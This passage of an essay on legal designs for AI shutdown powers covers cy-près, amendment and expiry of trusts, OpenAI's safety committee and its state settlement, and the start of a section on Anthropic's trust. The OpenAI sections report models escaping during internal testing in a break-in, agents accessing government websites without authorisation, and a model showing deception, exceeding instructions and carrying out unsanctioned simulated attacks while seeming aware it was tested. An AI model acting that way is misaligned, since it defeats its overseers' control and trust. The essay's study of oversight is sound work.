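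The court must then choose a substitute. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would look closest to the old wording, but it would soon go out of date too. The phrase "any dangerous model" would drop the founders' particular concern, much as the trustee's plan for Farrer's fund dropped the national debt. A better choice would be to cover any model that gives at least as much help with biological weapons as Heron 3 did, provided records of Heron 3's test results survive.

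Even then, the trustees might not be able to halt Kestrel. Cy-près can change what trustees must do with the rights they hold, but it does not give them new rights against other people. If Kestrel's developer promised only to stop Heron 3 and models above the threshold, a judge's changes to the trust would not extend that promise to Kestrel. The change would work if the developer had given the trustees a right to halt any of its models and only the trust document had limited how they could use that right.

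The best argument for extending the power is that the founders cared about the danger and used the name and the number only to describe it. Kestrel poses a worse form of the same danger. A judge in the Kensington case warned against "defeating the spirit of Lady Campden's gift by following strictly the letter", and letting Kestrel run because its training was efficient would defeat the founders' purpose in the same way.

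The best argument for letting the power lapse is that the developer agreed only to a limited restriction. Farrer and Buck had already given their money away, so a new purpose took nothing more from them. But extending a shutdown power puts a new burden on a company that may have signed only because the original restriction was narrow. If courts stretch such agreements, other developers will refuse to sign them. If the power lapses, a legislature can still regulate Kestrel, and it can hear from everyone affected.

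The case for extending the power seems stronger if the founding document states the danger and the developer granted a broad right. If the document contains only a name and a number, the power should probably lapse, because the court would have to invent the original purpose.

### Whether adaptation is a form of drift

Lopez argues that section 413 favours the public interest too heavily over the donor. On his reading, its looser "consistent with" standard could justify moving money from a Jewish reading room to teaching children about Christianity, since both promote education. He would reverse the presumption, so that courts assume a specific intent unless someone proves otherwise. If applied to shutdown authority, the same standard could turn a power to halt models that threaten mass deaths into a power to halt models that spread rumours, since both protect the public.

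Small changes can also accumulate. Under the English statute, once a court or the Charity Commission has altered a purpose, the altered version counts as the "original purposes" the next time. The next substitute must be close to that version rather than the founder's. In the succession example, each holder similarly passed on only part of what the last one had received. The court must still consider the spirit of the original gift, which gives the founder's reasons some weight.

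The reply is that refusing to adapt also defeats the founder's purpose, because a power to halt Heron 3 protects nobody once Heron 3 is no longer running. Trustees who cannot get a new definition from a court may also stretch the old one themselves, privately and without giving reasons.

The cases give some support to both sides. The judges in the Buck and Farrer cases kept close to what the donor had written, even when a looser reading would have done more good. The Jackson court moved further, against the wishes of four of the people Jackson had chosen. But in all three cases, someone with a lawyer argued against the change. A judge who hears only from the trustees, as in most of the requests Goldman described, is much more likely to approve drift from the original purpose.

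On balance, a shutdown trust is safer if a court can update the trust's description of dangerous systems but cannot change the danger it exists to prevent. The enforcer should have a duty to test any request for a change, at the trust's expense, and the judge should compare each new version with the founder's original.

The trustees should also apply early. Jackson's case took almost four years from the first hearing to the ruling, and the Buck case took two and a half. If they wait until Kestrel is ready for release, Kestrel may be obsolete too by the time a judge decides whether they can halt it.

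## Amendment, override and expiry

The founder of a shutdown power can spare later holders a long court case by including an amendment procedure in the founding document. But a procedure that lets honest people update the list of dangerous models may also let a developer delete the list.

### Who can change the terms

The simplest device is a reserved power to amend, which lets the founder rewrite the trust without anyone else's agreement. In states that follow the Uniform Trust Code on this point, founders have this power unless the document expressly makes the trust irrevocable. If Heron's developer set up a trust alone and its lawyers omitted the word "irrevocable", the company could cancel the veto just before a launch. Having four founders would hardly help, because under the code each could take back what it contributed, here its own special share. A person's reserved power normally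 ends at death, but a company can keep one indefinitely, and whoever buys the company may get it too. The founders could give up their power after two years, which is long enough to correct drafting mistakes.

The document could instead require the consent of all parties. Adult beneficiaries who all agree can often end a private trust, but a purpose trust has no beneficiaries. The contract behind the veto has parties, however, and the four developers and the trustees can cancel it if they all sign, without asking the public it protects. Heron's developer could wait for sympathetic trustees and offer its three competitors something in return, much as Princeton paid for a settlement that ended the Robertson family's oversight. Requiring the enforcers' consent as well would make this harder. Requiring unanimity would also obstruct good amendments, since Heron's developer could refuse any new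 test that Heron would fail.

A trust protector is a person, not one of the trustees, to whom the founder gives powers such as replacing trustees or amending the terms. A protector can act directly, often without anyone else's agreement, whereas an enforcer has to ask a court to act. This makes amendment quick, but it also means that a developer needs to win over only the protector, or whoever appoints the protector's successor. The founder could let the protector change the tests but not the purpose, and require written reasons and an enforcer's consent for any change. Those limits would achieve little if the protector could also replace the trustees with people who would never order a halt.

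Trustees can sometimes move a trust's property into a new trust with different terms, which American lawyers call decanting. They usually decide alone, though they may have to notify others. The original document is unchanged but no longer governs that property. The American statutes mostly concern trusts with named beneficiaries, so trustees of a purpose trust would more likely rely on a broad power in their own document. As the G Trust litigation suggests, that document should require the enforcers' consent to decanting, and each developer's charter should make any transfer of the special share void without that consent. If the charter instead cancelled the share's rights on transfer, the trustees could end the veto by giving the share away.

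A supermajority override lets a large majority, usually of shareholders, change the arrangement over the trustees' objections. Anthropic included one when it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Suppose an override at Heron's developer needs 75% of the votes, and shareholders with 30 of its 100 shares support the veto. They can block an override until the company sells 25 new shares to an investor who opposes the veto. Their shares are then 24% of the total, and the holders of the other 76% can remove the veto. A simple majority might also try to amend the clause that sets the 75% threshold, so amending that clause should require 75% too. New shares should carry no vote on an override.

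A developer can escape the original purpose through any one of amendment, override or expiry. For example, a 90% threshold for overriding a clause does not protect it if a protector acting alone can amend it.

### The case against rule by the dead

Making terms hard to change assumes that a founder is entitled to bind later people, and several writers have denied this. In *Foundation*, an encyclopedia article written in 1756, the French economist Turgot argued that founders cannot pass on their zeal. His example was a hospital ward, where a first-time visitor feels horror and pity while the staff hand out food and medicine mechanically. He thought inspectors grow lazy in the same way, so "supervisors themselves would need to be supervised".

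Turgot thought that even a foundation that escaped this decay would outlive its usefulness. Europe was still covered with leper hospitals although leprosy had almost disappeared, and such foundations survived partly because some people profited from them. He concluded that governments could redirect or abolish old foundations, and wrote that if everyone who had ever lived had a tombstone, the living would have to overturn the monuments to find land to farm.

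Thomas Jefferson derived a time limit from the objection in a letter of September 1789, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*. He held that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they have the right to use it and enjoy what it produces. He calculated from a French mortality table that most of the adults alive when a law passed would be dead after 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He concluded that every law and constitution expires after 19 years, and that anyone who enforces it longer is using force without right.

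Jefferson also considered the objection that later generations can repeal a bad law. He thought the power to repeal was no substitute for expiry, because factions take over public councils, bribery corrupts them, and every proposal meets obstacles. A shutdown power without an end date has the same problem if removing it requires the agreement of people who benefit from it.

In *Endowments* (1869), John Stuart Mill called it superstition to let a man who owned land five hundred years ago decide its use for as long as Britain lasted. But he wanted the law to protect a founder's purpose for a fixed term, perhaps fifty or a hundred years, so that unusual ideas had time to prove themselves without the majority's approval. After that the state could change the purpose, provided that the new one was also permanent, which would stop ministers from spending the fund whenever they were short of money.

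The English lawyer Sir Arthur Hobhouse argued in *The Dead Hand* (1880) that the will of the dead should not interfere with the advantages of the living. Higgins's *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?* quotes his complaint that society had entrusted "a vast power to fortuitous and irresponsible hands". The common objection was that donors would stop giving if later generations could overrule them. According to a review in The Spectator, Hobhouse pointed out that the Reformation began with widespread attacks on endowments but ended up producing many new ones. The philosopher Barry Lam (2019) goes further, arguing that no principled case for rights over wealth after death survives scrutiny.

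### Why later people might still be bound

Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), replied that the living inherit improvements as well as burdens, and owe something in return. Some debts, such as those taken on to repel an invasion, also benefit people not yet born. He also warned that if laws expired on a known date, factions would fight over what replaced them, property would lose value as the date approached, and a country might be left without a government. He preferred to treat people as having accepted an old law if they did not object to it.

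Some commitments are also valuable because later people cannot easily undo them. Each of the four developers might stop a dangerous model if it knew that the other three would do the same and could not change their minds after six months. A promise that any of them can cancel does not give that assurance, so the agreement is worth little unless it also binds the managers who replace those who made it.

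Lechterman (2023), in *That the Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, defends perpetual gifts without relying on natural rights of the dead. He argues that whether obeying dead donors leaves later people better off depends on why the two disagree. Thomas Betton, who died in 1723, left half the income from his estate "forever" to ransom British slaves in Turkey and Barbary. The trade ended in the 1830s, so following his instructions would have meant accumulating money with no use for it. Another donor, Marie Robertson, may have believed that government officials are more accountable than private contractors. Later people can dispute that belief but cannot show that it is false, and having to engage with it may improve their thinking. Lechterman would therefore release trustees from terms that rest on demonstrably false beliefs, but not from terms that are merely controversial.

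His distinction is useful for shutdown authority. "Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations are the dangerous ones" is a factual belief, and later holders should be able to drop it once it is wrong. "Faster cures do not justify a one-in-a-thousand risk of mass death" is a value judgement. Later holders should keep to it even if most of their contemporaries disagree, because people who want the cures now are putting pressure on those holders.

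### A power to stop something

Some arguments against perpetual endowments apply to AI better than others, and Turgot's point about zeal applies very well. Holders who read alarming test results every month will get used to them, as the hospital staff got used to groans, and they rarely have to do anything that would revive their concern.

His tombstone argument is much weaker here, because endowments tie up land and money, whereas an unused veto costs little more than the pay of its holders and their advisers. But that low cost also makes an obsolete veto easier to overlook than a leper hospital with no lepers, whose building people want for something else. The veto can go unnoticed until somebody finds a commercial or political use for it.

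The objection about self-government is stronger against an AI shutdown trust than against a charitable endowment. Lechterman points out that the living can counteract an old endowment by giving their own money to other causes, and that a democratic state can still legislate over it. Perpetual constitutions trouble him more, because they dominate later generations in a way that charities do not. A trust that could halt every leading model would be closer to a constitution than to a charity, since people could not offset a halt by funding other causes. The founders can answer part of this objection by accepting that a legislature may overrule the trust.

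Their best reply is that a halt can protect later generations' freedom. Jefferson himself objected to letting one person "eat up the usufruct" of the land for several generations to come. People who released an AI system that nobody could control would take choices from their descendants in much the same way. The next generation can still release a system that the holders stopped, but it may be unable to reverse a disaster caused by one they allowed.

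That reply works only for halts that can end. A permanent ban would also take a choice away from later people, and lifting it after forty years would not help patients who had died waiting for a drug the model might have found. The reply also works better for a clause that allows living holders to halt a model than for one that requires them to do so whenever it fails a test written decades earlier. The mandatory clause leaves much less to their judgement, so it has a greater need for an expiry date or a reliable way to update it.

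### Foundations with a closing date

Some philanthropists have avoided binding their successors indefinitely by giving their foundations a limited life. Julius Rosenwald, who ran the American retailer Sears, Roebuck, required his fund to close within 25 years of his death, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald’s Timeless Legacy of Donor Intent*. It closed in 1948, sixteen years after he died, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation. In magazine articles described in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald’s Crusade*, he attacked "perpetuities", or endowments meant to last forever, as wasteful and often harmful. He believed that donors should deal with their own generation's problems and trust later generations to deal with theirs.

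Chuck Feeney, who made his fortune from duty-free shops, gave away about $8 billion through the Atlantic Philanthropies. The foundation made its last grants in 2016 and closed in 2020. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Protecting Your Legacy* (2022) cites him as a believer in "giving while living", which lets donors tackle urgent problems and contribute their own time and business skills. According to the guide, attentive living donors are also far more likely to see their money used properly than donors who rely on a foundation they leave behind.

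In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that the Gates Foundation would spend about $200 billion over the next twenty years and close on 31 December 2045. He said there were too many urgent problems for him to hold on to the money. Under an older plan that Lechterman mentions, the foundation would have lasted until fifty years after the last death among Bill Gates, Melinda Gates and Warren Buffett. Founders can evidently move a closing date while they are alive. A developer with the same freedom could end a shutdown power just before an important release.

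Some evidence suggests that foundations change when their donors die. *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, an essay in the Vanderbilt Law Review, combined data on donors with a large archive of foundations' tax returns. It found that administrative costs relative to grants jump by about 12% as soon as the last living donor dies, so living donors may restrain managers. However, administrative costs are a rough measure of loyalty to a donor's wishes, because a foundation might hire more staff to work out what the donor would have wanted.

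Only some of the philanthropists' reasons apply to AI. Rosenwald and Feeney expected to do more good by spending sooner, but nobody can spend a shutdown power early. The schools that Rosenwald's fund helped to build remained after it closed, but a shutdown power that expired while the danger continued would leave no protection in place. The worry about successors does apply, since they cannot misuse an expired power. A time limit might also make developers more willing to sign, because they would know how long the restriction could last.

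### When a shutdown power expires

If the power lapses, as the law requires after 21 years for some purpose trusts, a developer can wait for it to end. Heron's developer could finish a new model in October and release it in January, when the trustees no longer had the right to object. A lapse could also let the developer restart a model that the trustees had halted a month earlier. The founding document should therefore let existing halts continue after the power ends, until a court or another named body has reviewed them. The special share and the key would have to remain in force for those models.

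Renewal by vote avoids automatic expiry, but the founder has to choose who votes. Trustees would be voting on whether to keep their own jobs, and developers on whether to keep restrictions on themselves. A separate panel of reviewers, perhaps chosen partly by lottery, would have less at stake.

The founder must also decide what happens if the vote fails. Suppose five reviewers vote independently every five years while the danger is still real, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly believing it has passed. If the power ends unless three vote to renew it, each review has a 5.8% chance of ending it by mistake, and there is a 26% chance that it will have ended by the fifth review. If the power continues unless four vote to end it, those chances are 0.7% and 3.3%.

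This safer default makes the power more likely to outlast the danger. If each reviewer has a 20% chance of wrongly voting to keep the power after the danger has passed, it will survive a review 26% of the time, compared with 5.8% if it needed three votes to continue. Jefferson's reasoning supports letting the power end by default, and Madison's supports letting it continue. For a danger that could kill thousands of people, Madison's default seems better.

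Mill's solution was to transfer control to the state. A public body could have a larger budget than the trust, and legislation could extend its authority to developers that never joined the arrangement. But officials might use an inherited veto to punish a company or bargain with another country. The veto would come from a company's charter, not a statute, so it might also lack the procedures a legislature would normally attach to such a power. The founders could adapt Mill's condition by transferring the veto only for the original purpose and letting the enforcers keep their right to sue. They cannot force a government to accept the transfer, so they would still need to say what happens if the government declines.

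### Entrenchment, delay or renewal

Founders can make terms unchangeable (hard entrenchment), allow changes only after a public waiting period (delay and notice), or make the whole power depend on repeated votes, as many legislatures do with emergency powers. Each design can lead to both errors:

| | How it can lead to a missed halt | How it can lead to a wrongful halt |
|---|---|---|
| Hard entrenchment | The tests go out of date and no longer identify dangerous models | Captured holders misuse a broad clause that nobody can narrow |
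| Delay and notice | A dangerous model appears while an updated test is still waiting to take effect | An obsolete restriction stays in force until the waiting period ends |
| Periodic renewal | After some quiet years, voters let the power end | Holders order unnecessary halts to show that they are still needed |

Hard entrenchment best protects the veto from a developer that wants to delete it. Its main risk is that the wording will be too narrow, which leads to missed halts, or too broad, which leads to wrongful ones.

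Requiring delay and notice makes it difficult to remove the power suddenly. If weakening it takes two years, a developer with a model ready for release next month gains nothing by winning a vote today, and the enforcers have time to sue. But a two-year wait for a new test could make the test useless, because the models it was meant to catch might already have been replaced. The founders could therefore delay only changes that weaken the power, and let updated tests take effect immediately within limits the developers accepted at the start. This approach risks wrongful halts more than wrongful failures to halt, but wrongful halts are usually easier to undo. Trustees would sometimes describe a weakening as an update, so an enforcer should be able to suspend any change while a court decides whether it weakens the power.

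Of these designs, periodic renewal with automatic lapse is the most likely to leave an AI running when it should be stopped, because the shutdown power can lapse when nobody is paying attention. It suits founders who worry more that holders will misuse the power than that they will hesitate to use it, for example if holders can stop hospital software over a fairly minor risk. If the power is meant to prevent mass deaths, the founders should probably entrench the clause that names this danger, delay any change that weakens the power, and let reviewers end it only by a large majority.

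## OpenAI's safety committee and the state attorneys general

Limits on amendment can stop a developer from deleting a shutdown power, but they cannot make anybody obey the people who hold it. OpenAI's directors learned this in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board, which controlled the business, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Reuters reported that other investors were considering a lawsuit. Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats. He rejoined the board the following March, after an outside investigation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*.

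The board had the right to dismiss Altman, but the employees and investors could withhold what OpenAI needed to operate. If the directors had held out, they might have kept full authority over a company with hardly any staff, while its former engineers built much the same models at Microsoft.

A halt might be easier to defend than the dismissal was. The board gave little explanation for removing a popular leader, whereas holders who stop a model can point to test results, and many of the staff may share their worries. But committee members who remember how the dismissal ended may never order a halt, because they expect to lose their seats if they do.

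### How the committee got its power

OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first the committee could only make recommendations, and its leaders included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was therefore helping to oversee his own work (OpenAI, 2024). That September it became an independent oversight committee with the authority to delay launches, as Peters reported for The Verge, and Altman was no longer a member. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency.

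The committee gained a veto less than a year after the board's defeat. But the board had granted the veto by resolution, and a board can usually reverse its own resolutions. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which a public benefit corporation would run the business and the nonprofit would have no more control than any other minority shareholder.

### How the settlement works

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court to block that plan. OpenAI changed it after they intervened, and in October 2025 they agreed not to object, subject to about twenty conditions. Delaware's conditions are in a statement of no objection, and California's are in a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), which lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it.

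Under these arrangements, a halt would work roughly as follows:

1. Before a major release, the company's leaders brief the committee on their safety evaluations.
2. The committee, which belongs to the nonprofit, can require changes or halt the release, even if the model is within the risk thresholds of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.
3. A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
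4. If the company's directors resist, the nonprofit can remove them and appoint others.
5. If the nonprofit's directors neglect the mission, an attorney general can take them to court.

The company's charter also requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security questions. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation can weigh what a delay would cost shareholders against the danger, but OpenAI's directors are not allowed to. They could still justify a release by citing the benefits it would spread or the danger of falling behind less careful rivals, and both arguments also favor shareholders.

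The memorandum mentions halting the release of models but not halting their training. The committee oversees safety practices during development, so it could perhaps demand a pause in training as a "mitigation measure". But its authority covers measures "up to and including" halting a release, and a company lawyer could argue that stopping a training run goes further.

The nonprofit must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes, including a change of control, a new mission in the company's charter and a cut in the nonprofit's right to appoint directors. It must also give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, though the memorandum sets no minimum period. The attorney general cannot veto a change under these terms, but the notice gives time to ask a judge to stop it. Three weeks may be enough, since the judge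 in the Hershey case froze the sale within two weeks.

The nonprofit's control depends on special shares, called Class N stock, which its board can give up. Giving them up would presumably count as a change of control and require notice, but a founder who wanted the arrangement to last would have forbidden it.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the settlement with the earlier arrangements. The advocates who wrote it, including former OpenAI employee Page Hedley, had campaigned against the restructuring.

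| | Before the restructuring | OpenAI's proposal of December 2024 | Settlement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What does the nonprofit control? | The management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's votes | Safety decisions and the choice of the company's directors |
| Does the nonprofit govern artificial general intelligence? | Yes | No | No, apart from the controls above |
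| What is its financial stake? | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above a cap | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus possible extra shares |

The financial stake gives the nonprofit a reason not to order a halt. It will receive extra shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this rewards speed and could bias the committee. But the stake also pays for the nonprofit's charitable work, and an attorney general responsible for charitable assets could hardly have ignored its value.

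### The wording of the mission

The settlement also protected the committee's purpose. The nonprofit's legal mission, as the Delaware Department of Justice states it, still mentions safety, but OpenAI has used other versions elsewhere. Its 2023 tax filing described the aim as AI that safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to make money. The 2024 filing mentioned neither safety nor money, and the policy agenda OpenAI (2026) published in June says only that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity.

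*OpenAI Report Card*, which a group of advocates published a year after the settlement, overstates this change by treating it as the removal of safety from the nonprofit's mission. The directors' duties depend on the certificate of incorporation. Under the memorandum, the mission in that certificate stayed the same through the restructuring, and the company had to adopt an identical one. The shorter version could still encourage drift, because employees and future directors will probably see it far more often than the certificate.

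The memorandum does not expressly require notice of a change to the nonprofit's certificate. But the company's mission must match the nonprofit's, so rewording the nonprofit's mission should mean rewording the company's, which does require notice.

The company must also follow the OpenAI Charter, a public statement of principles. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter one of the key concessions. Not For Private Gain agrees that the Charter is valuable but argues that the promise is not legally binding because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

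### The first year

When the settlement took effect, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. The other three members of his committee therefore had duties to both organisations. The nonprofit can replace the company's directors, but this power means little when the directors would be replacing themselves. Shareholders can also remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote.

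The memorandum required one more separate director within a year. In July 2026 two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards, so neither counted as separate. On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the safety committee. At the company he would be only a non-voting observer. His appointment brought the number of separate directors to two out of eleven.

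Christiano helped develop a standard method of training models from human feedback while working at OpenAI. He left in 2021 and founded a research centre that studies whether models might threaten their creators. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

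*OpenAI Report Card* describes the appointment as closer to public relations than to good governance, because it came during an uproar over safety. The timing supports that suspicion, but Christiano can vote on the committee whatever the motive for appointing him. After such a statement, he would also find it awkward to approve a dangerous release quietly.

Part-time directors also need staff who can tell them what the models do. OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026 as the company merged its safety and research groups (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of that month. OpenAI denied this, saying that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to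 Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the two sides agree that senior staff in separate teams now do the work, but disagree about whether this amounts to disbanding the team.

*OpenAI Report Card* counts Preparedness as the fourth safety team OpenAI has dissolved in roughly two years. OpenAI closed at least two of them before the settlement, so those closures do not show how it has behaved under the settlement. The report card dates the end of Preparedness to just before the Hugging Face break-in, whereas the Financial Times placed it weeks afterwards.

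Another criticism is based on the report card's claim that the nonprofit must properly staff and resource the committee, which the memorandum does not require. The closest clause requires the company to provide people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably requests for its mission, and lets the nonprofit's board decide if the two disagree. The committee's members could therefore ask for their own technical staff. Not For Private Gain had recommended such staff in 2025, arguing that part-time directors could not realistically oversee a company with thousands of employees on their own.

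The Hugging Face break-in shows why it matters that the committee's express power covers only releases. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026). They escaped during internal testing, so refusing to release the unreleased model would not have stopped the attack. OpenAI replied that, judging from later tests, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. This implies that the models had weaker safeguards during the internal test.

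California's attorney general is investigating the break-in, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. In October, the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents about their safety incidents.

### Who withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but also showed high levels of deception and tended to exceed its instructions without checking back.

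The public evidence suggests that the company's management decided to scrap Astra 6.1, with Jain as its spokesperson. Neither report mentions the committee, and Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes the decision as "seemingly unilateral". *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (CNMO科技, 2026) reports that the committee has the final say on new models, so it may have taken part in private. Alternatively, the staff may have withdrawn the model before the committee had anything to decide.

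OpenAI also announced its other slowdowns that summer and autumn in company statements. After its August pauses, it paused training of its most advanced models in September. It had by then disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. No public account appears to credit the committee with ever halting a release.

The committee's power might still have had some influence, because employees who expect a veto may hold a model back themselves. But the public record would look the same if the committee had done nothing. CNMO科技 reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents by the time of Christiano's appointment, and that OpenAI did not answer questions about his views.

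A better test would be a case where the company wanted to release a model and the committee had reason to object. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, may have been one. OpenAI said in its launch summary that the model was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope, and that it drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Later that month, as Jackson recounts, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in its own simulations the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, so neither result establishes how it behaves in ordinary use. If the committee approved the release, its reasons would show how it weighs such evidence, but OpenAI's launch summary does not mention the committee.

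Jackson thinks withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was probably right, but that no private company should make such decisions. Some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic. The decision therefore had a commercial cost that a less cautious management might not have accepted.

### Whether the nonprofit really controls the company

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The dismissal of Altman looks like an attempt to do so, but its failure supports Weissman's argument. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argues that OpenAI has functioned as a for-profit company since at least the month Altman was dismissed.

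The critics also doubt that the directors are independent. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's own board decide who qualifies. Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter, counted four of the company's eight directors in October 2025 as plausibly not independent. *OpenAI Report Card* cites documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman about OpenAI's $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a supplier in which Altman and D'Angelo, one of the safety committee's original members, held personal stakes. A long halt could reduce OpenAI's purchases from its suppliers. That does not prove that a director with a stake in one would oppose a halt, but a founder's conflict rules should cover suppliers as well as competitors.

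In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations", and that many of its critics' legal arguments would fail under a fair account of the facts. When the settlement took effect, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, said that the nonprofit remained in control. The nonprofit does have formal legal control, since it alone appoints the company's directors, but critics object that nearly all the people who exercise this power also sit on the company's board.

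OpenAI has given a more practical answer by arranging outside assessments. In November 2026 it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. The programme includes discussions with employees and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. The programme could give the committee evidence that does not come from the managers it supervises. But the assessments are voluntary, and the settlement does not require OpenAI to continue them.

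### Whether the attorneys general will act

The attorneys general of California and Delaware are better equipped to supervise OpenAI than regulators are to supervise most charities. Senior company staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. Both sides have accepted the authority of a San Francisco court over any dispute. California can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, and Delaware hired its own lawyers and financial advisers for the original review.

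These arrangements suit corporate transactions better than decisions about models. The nonprofit has to pay for experts only when they review a change that requires 21 days' notice, such as a change of control. If the attorney general wanted specialists to examine the evidence for releasing Astra, the state might have to pay. The regular meetings are with the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee, not its safety committee, and the memorandum does not require OpenAI to hand over the safety committee's decisions. The attorney general might be able to obtain those records under the state's broader powers over charities, but only if someone thought to request them.

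Their incentives are mixed. Six of the memorandum's nine opening recitals concern OpenAI's ties to California or its benefits to the state, such as jobs and tax revenue. No recital mentions safety, although several of the conditions that follow do. Moving either headquarters out of California requires the same notice as changing the company's mission. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state among his achievements, alongside the priority for safety. As in the Hershey case, an elected attorney general might put local jobs first.

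Obsolete reports that OpenAI executives had told the Wall Street Journal the company might leave California if it did not get its way on the restructuring. Altman, however, said he had assured Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. Obsolete argues that the attorneys general had the power to block the restructuring but, for political reasons, chose not to use it. This is not fully convincing, because they won concessions, and a lawsuit might have failed and left the nonprofit with less control than the settlement gave it.

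Both offices have also shown that they will put pressure on OpenAI, though each time the harm was already in the news. In September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, they told the board in a letter that OpenAI's mission required safe deployment and that they would enforce this. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said after the settlement that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". California opened its investigation within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in.

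Bonta's successors as attorney general will inherit the memorandum, but one of them could agree with OpenAI to end it, and the memorandum gives nobody else a right to object. Critics such as Not For Private Gain would probably lack standing to challenge that decision, as the Friends of the Barnes did in their case.

On this evidence, the attorneys general are likely to respond to a sale of the company, a move out of California or a public scandal, but less likely to notice that the committee has failed to order a halt. Not For Private Gain suggested that the attorneys general require the committee to record its reasons when it makes each important safety decision, including whether to release a model. This would need no new law. California's attorney general could start by asking, at the next quarterly meeting, who decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

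## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose most of the company's directors, who can halt a release. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, the trustees cannot halt one themselves, so their shutdown authority works only if the directors agree with them or if they can find replacements who do.

### How the trust works

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021 and announced the current version in 2023. The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design it as the company's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that five voting trustees make its decisions. A Delaware trust institution is also a trustee, but it has only a few administrative powers, which help keep the trust under Delaware law.

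The trust has the same purpose as the company, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trustees must also ensure that the company balances this aim against its shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people affected by its conduct. Because that balance includes profit, a court would probably not treat the trust as a charity. An attorney general would then have no general duty to supervise it, whereas the attorneys general of California and Delaware have that duty for OpenAI's nonprofit.

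Anthropic's directors must strike the same balance even on safety questions, where OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission. Gadinis (2026) points out that in July 2026 Delaware's Court of Chancery confirmed the duty to balance.

The trustees' power comes from a single Class T share, which pays them nothing. Since February 2026, the share has let them elect and remove four of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Shareholders elect the other three.

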